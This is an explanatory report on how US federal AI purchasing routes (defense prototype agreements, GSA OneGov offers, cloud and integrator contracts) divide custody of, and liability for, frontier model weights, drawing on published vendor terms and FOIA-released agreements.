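# How US government AI contracts divide liability for the security of model weights

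## Model weights and the ways the US government buys AI

The main product of training an AI model is a very large set of numbers, the model weights. The weights determine what the model produces from any input, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company that made it. US agencies now buy access to models from OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), and some of these models run on the classified networks of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Agencies buy AI under several quite different kinds of contract, and who must guard the weights and who pays if they leak depend on the contract.

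### Why a copy is permanent, and why an agency may never hold one

Engineers also call the weights parameters. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, explains that parameters encode what a model has learned in training. It says performance also depends on other things, such as the architecture (the layout of the calculation) and the training data. Training data is not needed once training ends, so a thief who has the weights can run the model with software that matches the architecture and enough computing hardware.

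Model weights are easier to steal in full than an AI company's other secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with the methods and know-how behind a model. Know-how is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Weights form a single digital artifact, so they are easy to name in a contract, but one successful copying operation takes everything.

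A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way a company disables a stolen password by changing it, because the weights run on the thief's own machines and never need to contact the developer. A court can order the holder to delete the file, but no one can then prove that no other copy exists. The useful things a contract can do about weight exposure (any unauthorised access to, or copying of, the weights) are therefore to make it less likely and to settle who pays for it.

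An agency can use a model without holding its weights. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and offer an application programming interface, or API, through which other software sends requests. The model runs on those servers. As NTIA describes it, users submit inputs and receive outputs but cannot access the weights.

Different parties can therefore hold ownership, custody and a licence. Ownership is legal title. Under the services agreement that OpenAI attaches to federal orders, the customer receives no ownership rights. Custody is physical or administrative control of the systems that store and run the weights, so a cloud company whose servers hold a developer's model has custody of weights it does not own. A licence is permission to use what somebody else owns. For example, a federal customer receives a non-exclusive right to use OpenAI's services for the length of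 the agreement.

A customer without custody of the weights can still try to imitate a model by querying it repeatedly and training another model on the answers, though the imitation usually falls well short of the weights themselves. OpenAI's older federal terms prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks," and its current terms forbid reverse engineering and, with some exceptions, using outputs to build competing models.

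### Four buying routes

**Prototype agreements.** The Defense Department can sign an "other transaction" under 10 U.S.C. 4022, a prototype contract not governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, describes the two sides as starting from a "blank sheet of paper". A standard FAR clause on security or liability applies only if the negotiators write it in.

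The statute requires at least one of four conditions: a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part, all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors, industry shares the cost, or a senior official approves an exception. Some very large firms count as nontraditional, and a GAO table lists Microsoft as one of them. After a successful prototype, the department can award production work to the same company without a new competition if it awarded the original agreement competitively. It may use another such agreement or a standard FAR contract, which would apply different default rules on each party's obligations.

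On this route the developer contracts with the department directly. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced four such awards in July 2025, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's award went to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. For the other three, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* lists Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC, the last evidently the entity behind the award that CDAO announced as xAI's. The signatory matters for liability because a contract ordinarily binds only the company that signs it. If that company is a subsidiary with few assets, a claim against it may be worth little unless the parent has given a guarantee.

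**GSA schedule orders.** The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates offers and long-running "schedule" contracts from which all federal agencies can order, often through a reseller. For example, the reseller Carahsoft publishes OpenAI's services agreement with the stamp "GSA Approved 4.30.26". The agency places its order with the reseller and pays it, but the services agreement names the customer and OpenAI as its parties, so the developer has a direct contract with the agency over use of the model. Federal buyers call such attached vendor terms a commercial supplier agreement.

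GSA has also made agreements directly with developers, signing with OpenAI and Anthropic at nominal prices in August 2025. Wakeman (2025), in *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that a rival seller, Ask Sage, objected that the agreements failed federal security requirements and avoided competition. GSA can end such an agreement quickly, and for every agency at once. According to Anthropic's March 2026 complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, GSA ended the company's agreement, which made its services unavailable through that agreement to all three branches of government. The Defense Department had just moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. A federal judge has since overturned the designation, according to The Intercept's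 *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

**Purchases through a cloud company.** An agency that already rents computing from a cloud company can use a model that company hosts. The agency signs with the cloud company, which has its own agreement with the developer. The developer may have no contract with the agency unless the cloud company attaches the developer's terms to the order. Agencies' cloud contracts can be large. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a 2022 defense cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Google also develops models, so when it hosts its own, the same corporate group is both host and developer.

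The Defense Department made this route less distinct in May 2026. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, reported that the department had reached agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put AI systems on classified networks. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* notes that Microsoft and Amazon also supply the computing environments in which models run. The department may therefore have one direct contract with a model's developer and another with its host. Which contract covers a theft from the host's servers would depend on wording the department has not published.

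An agency can buy AI through an integrator, a company that assembles other firms' products into one system. The agency signs a contract with the integrator, and the integrator signs one with the developer, so the developer has no direct contract with the agency. Duties reach the developer only by flow-down, meaning that the main contractor must pass them on to its suppliers. A developer with a complaint about how the agency handles its weights would ordinarily have to pursue it through the integrator.

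In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with the data analytics company Palantir and with Amazon Web Services to reach defense and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. By February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, which Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) attributes to the Palantir partnership. Anthropic also held its own prototype agreement during the same months. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, treats the two as separate channels, so Claude reached the Department of War under at least two sets of terms. There were probably more, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* of customers who use Claude "as a direct part of contracts with the Department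 of War", and each of those customers has its own contract.

### What the contracts promise to pay

Press coverage regularly confuses two contract terms, ceiling and obligation. A ceiling is the most that the government may pay under an agreement. OpenAI's prototype agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. An obligation is the money that the government has legally committed so far, which for OpenAI was $1,999,998 at the time of award, or one percent of the ceiling. The same confusion appears in databases. HigherGov summarises the AIQ Phase award as worth "up to $1,999,998", directly above the department's own notice of a $200 million value. The difference matters for liability wherever a contract ties damages to money received, since the fees paid may be a small fraction of the ceiling.

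An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or the claims made against it. OpenAI, for instance, promises to cover what a federal customer owes a third party who alleges that OpenAI's services infringe their intellectual property. An indemnity covers only the events it lists, so this one does not cover stolen weights.

OpenAI's federal terms cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event that led to the claim. An agency that paid $500,000 in that period would in general owe at most another $500,000. The cap has exceptions, including gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A frontier model's weights are worth far more than one agency's annual fees, so in a dispute over copied weights the exceptions would matter more than the cap.

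### Three places from which someone could copy the weights

Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence* reports that RAND researchers identified five environments in which weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public API deployment and deployment on a customer's premises. For liability, it is more useful to sort these into three groups by who runs the machines.

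The developer's own systems come first because every model starts there. A theft from those systems may be unrelated to any government purchase, even if an agency is a customer at the time.

A cloud host's systems hold the weights when the developer rents computing to serve its model, or when the host sells the model to its own customers. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's classified defense work as a "cloud-only deployment" with safety software that OpenAI runs and no models on edge devices (hardware in the field, such as a drone). Under that arrangement the military would not hold the weights on edge devices, but OpenAI does not name the host or mention the weights.

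The developer's position is weakest at a government-run site, such as an agency's own data centre, where the agency or its contractor controls the doors, the staff and the access logs. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). That loss of control would be normal at a government-run site, but it would also fit a sealed-off region of a commercial cloud, so the filing does not show who has custody of the weights.

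The way the government buys a model does not determine where its weights are stored. A prototype agreement can put the model in a cloud, and an integrator's subcontract can put it on government machines. Copies can also be in several places at once, and they are normally identical. If a model's weights turned up for sale, investigators could not tell from the file alone which site had lost them, unless the developer had marked each copy. Each custodian could blame the others, and a claim for damages usually fails if the claimant cannot show who caused the loss.

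Some suppliers don't have to keep their model weights secret because they publish them. Nvidia's agreement, for example, centres on its Nemotron models, which TechSpot describes as open to inspection and modification.

### What the public record can and cannot show

Much of what is public about the defense agreements comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, obtained more than 400 pages on the four 2025 agreements and their amendments, many of them heavily redacted. The government withheld descriptions of newer deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated February 27, 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight" whose text is entirely blacked out. As of September 2026, The Intercept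 was still waiting for the equivalent classified-network documents from the other companies.

The released text is not fully reliable either. One released OpenAI document contained a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), when its reporters asked about the document, a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed it as the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later wrote that it was not the final version. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date. OpenAI maintains that it rejected the wording. None of the released documents is marked as a draft, so readers cannot tell from the documents alone whether a given clause ever took effect.

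Published vendor terms are easier to use, because anyone can read OpenAI's agreement in full, but they are only defaults. If the order form conflicts with the main text of that agreement, the order form prevails, and agencies rarely publish order forms. Draft clauses can also be read in full, but they bind nobody until a contract includes them. GSA proposed one for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026, and the website Cloud Publica reports that GSA extended the comment period after industry objected. The parties' own statements fill some gaps, but companies choose what to put in a blog post, and Anthropic made its statement about control of deployed models while suing the department.

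Entire purchases may also be missing from the public record. Toh and Ayoub point out that defense bodies with intelligence missions may keep their AI spending classified, and that the military's AI inventories are secret. Secrecy also extends beyond the frontier-model agreements. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reported that an Air Force release on a generative AI test consisted of whole pages of redactions.

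The lack of a duty to protect model weights in an agreement's public text therefore doesn't show that the contract imposes none. The duty may be in a redacted passage or in an attachment that the government has not released. Weight security is a likely subject for redaction because FOIA exempts properly classified information and confidential business information, and a clause describing how a company protects its weights could qualify as either. Vendors can also object to disclosure. OpenAI's federal terms require an agency to withhold the company's confidential information from a FOIA response until OpenAI has had a chance to review the request and object.

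## The 2025 defense prototype agreements and their amendments

In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed prototype agreements with four model developers, committing small sums. It later amended at least one of the agreements, OpenAI's, to put the company's technology on classified networks. Terms written for a research project worth about $2 million now govern a working military deployment, unless the amendment replaced them.

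### Four awards of the same size

OpenAI's agreement came first, in June 2025, under the number HQ0883-25-9-0012. Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase, the entity behind the xAI award, followed in July under the next three numbers. Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. The Defense Department's notices for OpenAI, Google and AIQ Phase use nearly the same words to describe the work, which is to develop prototype "frontier" (most advanced available) capabilities for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" problems. OpenAI expected its work to include analysing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

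The department obligated $1,999,998 to each of the four companies at award, or just under $8 million in total against combined ceilings of $800 million. The department's notice for Google, reposted in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), lists this amount, as do the notice for AIQ Phase and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, the database entry for Anthropic.

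Public sources differ on how long the agreements last. The notices for Google and AIQ Phase estimated that work would finish in July 2026, about a year after signing, but the database entries for both run for two years. Anthropic also announced a two-year agreement. HigherGov shows OpenAI's end date moving from June 15, 2026 to June 15, 2027, and the potential value of its award rising by one dollar, to $1,999,999. By then the department had added work on classified networks, so either that work brought almost no new money under this agreement or the public record omits the increase.

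OpenAI also had other government work, so this agreement may not be the only one that bears on its weights. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that its partners already included the Air Force Research Laboratory and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, describes a $3.5 million contract for AI platform training, larger than anything the department had publicly committed under the prototype agreement. He also reports that a security researcher had inserted two fictitious subawards to OpenAI into official procurement databases, so small entries in them may be unreliable.

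The database records list the awards as competed, so the Defense Department may still be able to award production work without a new competition. No public record shows that it has done so for any of the four awardees.

### What an ordinary contract would have fixed

In an ordinary defense purchase, regulations supply much of the contract's text. The contracting officer inserts standard clauses on termination, data rights and the protection of defense information. If the officer rejects a contractor's claim, the Contract Disputes Act lets the contractor appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In a prototype agreement, the parties must write their own terms on all of these points or leave them out.

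Agencies usually draft prototype agreements from templates. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) publishes one for section 4022 agreements, *Other Transaction for Prototypes*, under which a company may propose edits with its reasons and DARPA may reject the edits. The four 2025 agreements came from a different Defense Department office, CDAO, and nothing public shows that it used DARPA's wording. Still, the template is an example of where one part of the department begins a negotiation.

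#### Data and termination

DARPA's template defines data as recorded information in any form, including software and trade secrets. The definition does not mention model weights, but they would fit it. The government receives unlimited rights in prototype-related data that the company develops under the agreement and in data delivered under the reporting requirements. Unlimited rights allow the government to use, copy, release or disclose the data for any purpose and to let others do the same. For three years after the agreement ends, the government may also demand delivery of data that the company generated under the agreement.

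Under this wording, the government's rights in model weights depend largely on when the developer trained them. Weights finished before the award are not a product of the agreement, so the government would gain unlimited rights in them only if the company delivered them under the reporting requirements. Weights retrained as part of the funded work are much more likely to be covered by those rights. Anthropic was already describing its Claude Gov models as products when it announced its award, so at least those versions predate the agreement. A developer could also ask for the narrower "government purpose rights", which the template defines but does not use in its data article. These would bar the government from using or disclosing the weights for non-government purposes.

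The termination article favours the government. DARPA can end the agreement by written notice after consulting the company, but the company can only request termination, with 60 days' notice, and DARPA may refuse. A developer that stopped trusting the security of a government site holding its weights would therefore have no right to withdraw under this article. The article also does not require either side to return or delete the other's data when the agreement ends.

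#### Disputes and damages

Under the template, a company must bring any claim through DARPA's own procedure:

1. The two sides try to settle the matter by discussion.
2. If that fails, the aggrieved side gives written notice of the facts and the remedy it wants. It can then ask for a joint decision by DARPA's senior procurement executive and an executive whom the company appoints.
3. The other side has 30 days to state its position, and the two executives have another 30 days to decide. A joint decision binds both sides.
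4. If they cannot agree, either side can take the dispute to DARPA's deputy director, who may decide it alone. That decision is final "to the extent permitted by law".

Under this procedure, a dispute that arose more than three months before the written notice cannot support a claim, unless DARPA's director waives the limit in the interests of justice. This limit is poorly suited to the theft of weights, which a developer may discover long after it happens. Much would depend on whether the dispute "arose" when the weights were copied or when the two sides first disagreed about it, which the template does not specify.

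Under the template, either side can recover only direct damages, up to the amount that DARPA had paid out when the dispute arose. The template also rules out claims against DARPA for lost profits and for consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach of contract. When someone copies a developer's weights, the developer mostly loses future revenue and its lead over competitors, so most of the loss would probably be excluded. The cost of investigating the security breach is more likely to count as direct damages.

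If DARPA had paid a company $800,000 for completed milestones when a dispute over copied weights began, the company could recover at most $800,000, however valuable the model. Before the first milestone payment, it could recover nothing. The same limit applies to government claims against the company. Unlike the cap in OpenAI's federal vendor terms, the damages clause has no exception for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A separate article limits the government's total financial liability to the money it has obligated. If OpenAI's agreement contained that article, the limit would be the recorded figure of $1,999,999, not the $200 million ceiling.

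#### Security and foreign access

The template's security article covers the government's information on the company's systems. It requires the company to follow a federal security standard and to report a cyber incident within 72 hours. It does not similarly require DARPA to protect the company's information on government systems, a protection that a developer would need if its weights were at a government site.

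Another article applies if technology developed under the agreement goes to a foreign firm without DARPA's approval. The company must then refund the money DARPA paid to develop it and give the government a permanent licence. Theft by a foreign intelligence service probably would not trigger the refund, because the article's examples of a transfer are sales and licences. But the list of examples is not exhaustive, so a developer would want the text to exclude theft expressly.

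Under the template, the agreement takes precedence over its attachments, and both take precedence over the company's proposal. A developer therefore cannot override the agreement's terms by attaching its standard licence to its proposal. To change the cap or gain a right to withdraw, it has to get new wording into the agreement itself.

### The 400 pages from the records lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted the released documents on its website. The Intercept's two September 2026 articles about them mention no clause on model weights, damages, disputes or termination. The articles focus mainly on military uses and the companies' limits on them, and the government blacked out much of the text, so such clauses may well exist.

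The articles describe in detail an "information sharing" provision that appears in all four agreements. The companies agreed to provide access to their best language models and to brief the department on model performance, current and likely future applications, and how they expect the technology to mature. In return, they could receive test datasets for military uses, briefings on operational missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. Google agreed to brief the department on adversaries' AI tactics, in both classified and unclassified settings.

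A company can give access through an API, so this provision does not by itself oblige anyone to hand over weights. The briefings, however, can disclose know-how. The quoted passages do not cover how the department must protect what the companies tell its officials, or what it owes the companies if an official passes that information on.

The Intercept reports that the agreements with all four companies also have the parties work on the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The published excerpts do not show whether refinement means further training or adjusting instructions and surrounding software. Further training would create new weights, and under wording like DARPA's those weights would be data that the company developed with government money. Adjusting instructions and software would leave the weights unchanged.

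The companies must also supply forecasts of the risks their upcoming models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when reporting on the risks of their own products. Her objection would also apply to weight security, because a developer has reasons to play down weaknesses in its own defenses. An agency that relies on the developer's forecasts may have no independent check.

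The later documents are heavily redacted, including the descriptions of newly added deliverables, the things the company must hand over. Any requirement to install a copy of the weights on a government system would probably appear in those descriptions or in a technical attachment.

### OpenAI's amendments of February 2026

The public can follow changes to OpenAI's agreement more closely than changes to the others, though the record still has a serious gap. The department labelled one updated version P00003. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document recording their agreement to an expanded P00003. The text released under that label requires OpenAI to provide, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as models designed for national security uses that have "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom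 decline a request.

OpenAI and the department both deny that the signed agreement contains that definition. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the department had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI objected. The records request had asked for final, executed documents and excluded drafts. After the government's lawyer withdrew the confirmation of the text, Trevor Tiedeman, an official in the department's research office, told The Intercept that the file might be a draft but he was unsure what it was. He promised a full account of the error and then stopped replying.

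OpenAI's denial is broader than the department's. Evans said that OpenAI had "never agreed" to such language, while the department's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. Bliss's statement would be true even if the February 6 version had contained the phrase and a later amendment had removed it. OpenAI's denial covers that case too, but the company did not produce the contract to support it. The signature form doesn't settle the matter either, because the signatures and the disputed text are in separate documents.

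The dispute over refusals also matters for the security of the weights. Developers usually make a model refuse less by training it further, which produces a second set of weights alongside the commercial one. If OpenAI built mission models this way, someone who copied their weights would get a capable system without many of the usual safeguards, which would be worse for the public than a copy of the commercial model.

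On February 27 OpenAI signed another amendment, which would be P00004 if the department numbered it in sequence. It permits use of OpenAI's services across the military's classified networks. The government released the heading about mission models but blacked out everything beneath it. The amendment also has a redacted "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no counterpart to that section, but this is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government has not yet released Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks.

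Under one readable new clause in the released document, OpenAI will place engineers with the military to help government staff install and use the system. They may work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. OpenAI's post on the agreement gives a similar account, mentioning engineers with security clearances and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The engineers might notice if someone mishandled a copy of the model, but the clause as reported gives them a support role. It does not make them custodians of the weights or give OpenAI a right to inspect the servers.

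OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI publicly defended its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons the next day, and it has since said that the signed agreement contains them. OpenAI had good reason to publicise those limits and much less reason to publicise who would pay for a security failure, so its silence on liability is weak evidence about the contract's liability terms.

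### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

The first reports of the classified-network agreements of May 1, 2026, such as DW's, named seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* adds Oracle. Anthropic was absent because of its dispute with the department. SpaceX was included because it had merged with xAI earlier in the year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If xAI's prototype agreement passed to SpaceX, the department may need to formally recognise the new owner before giving it a production award. DARPA's template, for example, allows such an award to the original company or to "a recognized successor in interest".

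The companies are to provide resources to deploy their products at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The department uses impact levels to grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 6 is for classified data, and Level 7 is for the most sensitive data, including top secret. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, runs at Level 5, which is for sensitive but unclassified data. DefenseScoop could not determine whether all eight companies were already authorised for the higher levels, and the department did not answer its questions.

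An impact level is useful evidence about security, but it does not allocate liability. The strict controls on a level 7 system would make it harder for an outsider to copy weights stored there. However, the department sets those controls to protect its own data, and a developer could not claim damages for a breach of them unless its contract gave it that right. A classified site also makes it harder for the developer to learn of a breach, because its staff may need clearances to be told.

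Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had sought out open-source suppliers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A leak of model weights would affect each group differently. Reflection and Nvidia publish models, so copying a published model would do them little harm, though the department would still care if someone tampered with the files. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX sell access to models whose weights they keep secret, and they would bear the commercial loss. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle may hold another company's weights, in which case the promise to protect those weights could be in a contract between two private companies that the government never signed.

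This sorting is provisional because, as SiliconANGLE noted, it is unclear which products the contracts cover. The department also has not disclosed what kind of contract it used. OpenAI, Google and xAI already had prototype agreements that it could amend. The other five had no 2025 frontier agreement to amend, so the department must have used some other contract with them, such as a new prototype agreement or an existing cloud contract. Without knowing which, outsiders cannot tell whether ordinary procurement clauses apply or the parties negotiated their own.

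Almost all the reported terms concern how the department may use the models. DefenseScoop quotes the department's phrase "lawful operational use". According to an unnamed source in *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026), the department agreed to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and to respect Americans' civil and constitutional rights. Neither account mentions weights, custody or damages.

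In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked seven of the eight companies, all except OpenAI, to release the full text of their contracts. The department had published almost nothing about the limits on military use, according to her office (2026). TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reported that OpenAI's complete agreement was also still unpublished in September.

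## GSA's government-wide offers and the vendor terms beneath them

Civilian agencies can buy models from the same four developers through GSA, and much more of the paperwork for these purchases is public. GSA announces its prices, and the reseller Carahsoft publishes the vendor terms that come with an order.

### The nominal offers of 2025

GSA made the offers under OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates with software makers for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced the first AI offer, OpenAI's, on August 6, 2025. Each participating agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for large organisations, for $1. Six days later GSA (2025) announced a $1 price for Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, and opened the offer to Congress and the courts as well as executive agencies.

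Google's offer followed on August 21, at $0.47 per agency. GSA (2025) described Gemini for Government as a bundle of models, search, image and video generation, and tools for building AI agents. xAI then undercut the other vendors, charging $0.42 for 18 months of access to its Grok 4 models. GSA called this the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement to that point. Carahsoft resold all four products.

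GSA's pages are inconsistent about whether the $1 price is per agency or per user. The 2025 announcements give it per agency, but *OneGov IT*, GSA's guide for government buyers, listed ChatGPT at $1 per user in May 2026. An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1 at the per-agency price and $10,000 at the per-user price. The difference matters for liability because the vendor terms tie it to the fees paid.

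### What replaced them in 2026

OpenAI was the first of the four to move away from the nominal price. In September 2026, GSA announced a 27-month agreement, starting October 1, under which agencies pay half price for tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The agreement has no platform fee or minimum order, and state, local and tribal governments can also use it.

The new agreement also includes GSA's "AI terms and conditions", which GSA described as a way to safeguard government data. In its announcement, GSA did not say whether these terms match the AI clause it drafted in March, and it did not mention the developer's property, such as the weights.

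On February 27, 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA removed the company from the schedule and from USAi.gov, GSA's platform for trying out AI models. A federal court in California paused the president's order on March 26, and GSA then withdrew its announcement and restored the earlier arrangements. GSA's buyer guide still showed no Anthropic offer in May, so Anthropic's discount may have taken longer to return than its schedule listing.

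By September the $1 price was back on GSA's website. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reported that it would now run until October 31. On October 27, GSA and Anthropic announced a 40% discount on usage, again with no minimum purchase. The discount covers the API as well as the two Claude products, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*.

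GSA signed this deal to buy Claude at a discount while the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic was still in force. The Intercept had reported that a federal judge overturned the designation. Business Today's later article, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, reports that a California court struck down a related government action in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation itself on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13.

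Google has kept its old price through two extensions. Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reported the second one in November, three days after the previous deal had expired. The table gives the prices in GSA's *Buy SI* as of November 25, 2026. (The federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

| Developer | Product | 2025 price per agency | Price in late November 2026 |
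|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |
| xAI | Grok | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027 |

### How an order fits together

A OneGov offer mainly sets a price, and the contract underneath it is usually an older one held by the reseller. Carahsoft's schedule contract with GSA began in August 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released, and Carahsoft's *OneGov Offerings Available Now* gives its current end date as August 2028. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule in August 2025. GSA says it is running many early OneGov offers through resellers as a transition and wants to contract directly with the makers over time.

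The agency then places its own order. GSA tells buyers that they must still follow the ordinary ordering rules in FAR 8.4 when they use a OneGov price, which includes obtaining quotes and documenting their choice. An agency may also authorise one of its contractors, in writing, to order at the OneGov price, in which case the contractor's staff may be the people using the model.

The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that Carahsoft publishes binds Anthropic PBC and the ordering agency directly, as OpenAI's terms do. Anthropic's terms take effect on the start date of the agency's first order. OpenAI, L.L.C. signed OpenAI's older terms, while OpenAI Public Sector LLC signed the defense prototype agreement. An agency would take complaints about price or delivery to Carahsoft and complaints about the model to the developer.

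Not every OneGov product follows that structure. Perplexity, an AI search company, charges each federal agency $0.25 for a service that runs several companies' models. An agency that uses a frontier model through this service buys from Perplexity and may have no agreement with the company that trained the model. The 2026 deals also let agencies buy through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud company's terms may apply as well.

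#### Which document prevails

Each side has written a conflict rule that favours its own documents. An older OpenAI agreement on Carahsoft's website ranks OpenAI's published policies first, then the order form, then the agreement itself. It also declares any terms in the agency's purchase order "null and void". The current terms still rank the order form above the main text.

GSA's standard clause for commercial purchases, GSAR 552.212-4, has long contained a paragraph on commercial supplier agreements that overrides any conflicting vendor term. For a federal order under that clause, the paragraph should therefore defeat a vendor's claim that its own policies come first. Vendor terms that do not conflict with federal rules generally survive, probably including an ordinary cap on damages.

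The exact wording may vary between orders because the government has been rewriting the FAR. GSA says it aims to adopt commercial terms wherever possible and keep only essential government-specific requirements. If it succeeds, future orders may leave more of the vendor's terms unchanged.

### Commercial terms that federal rules strike out

A software company's standard contract usually has several terms that a federal agency cannot accept. The best known requires the customer to indemnify the vendor. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, and an open-ended promise to cover a vendor's losses would do that. OpenAI therefore acknowledges in its older federal terms that the customer has no authority to indemnify anyone.

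The next sentence of the same agreement partly reverses this. The customer "will pay for any loss, liability or expense" arising from its breaches, its own applications or its content. For breaches, the customer must pay only after a court has found it liable or it has agreed to settle. The wording leaves unclear whether that condition also covers applications and content. Any part of this duty that creates an unlimited debt is probably unenforceable against a federal agency.

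GSA's clause also changes who controls a lawsuit. A company that promises to defend its customer normally wants control of the case, but only the Justice Department may represent the United States. OpenAI's older terms acknowledge the department's role but, two paragraphs later, give the indemnifying party "sole control of defense and settlement". The federal rule would prevail. Contradictions like this suggest that someone adapted a commercial contract for government use without fully rewriting it.

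GSA's clause bars a subscription from renewing without the express consent of an authorised official, and Carahsoft tells buyers of the OpenAI offer that their subscriptions do not renew automatically. The clause also deletes any term that chooses state or foreign law. Federal law governs the OpenAI agreement, which sends disputes with a federal customer through the Contract Disputes Act.

Vendors also often change their terms by posting a new version online. GSA's clause requires the government's agreement to any material change. Under OpenAI's older terms, later policy updates apply only if the customer agrees to them, but using a new service counts as agreeing.

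These protections cover federal customers, so a state or tribal government that orders at the new OneGov prices has to rely on its own law to remove an unacceptable term.

### What OpenAI's filed terms say about the weights

The older agreement is undated, but Carahsoft's copy was online by December 2024, eight months before the first OneGov AI offer. GSA approved the current version on April 30, 2026. The older text, or a version between the two, probably governed the first year for an agency that accepted the $1 offer in August 2025.

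#### The customer's promise not to extract the model

The older agreement does not contain the words "weights" or "parameters", but its ban on model extraction also covers any other attempt to discover the service's "underlying components", a description that easily includes weights. The customer also must not extract data except through permitted use of the API, or buy, sell or transfer API keys (the credentials that let software send requests), and it must hold its users to the same rules.

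OpenAI's agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account. If an intruder stole an agency employee's login and sent millions of queries to train an imitation of the model, OpenAI could argue that the agency was responsible, even though it took no part in the attack. The agency would also have to report the intrusion promptly after learning of it. No clause requires OpenAI to tell the agency about an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, though other federal rules may.

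OpenAI's quickest remedy would be to cut off access, and it reserved the right to suspend a customer to prevent a security risk. But in the same section it agreed to keep performing while a formal dispute is pending, and GSA's clause also restricts suspension by the vendor. It is therefore uncertain how far OpenAI could go against a federal agency it suspected of extraction.

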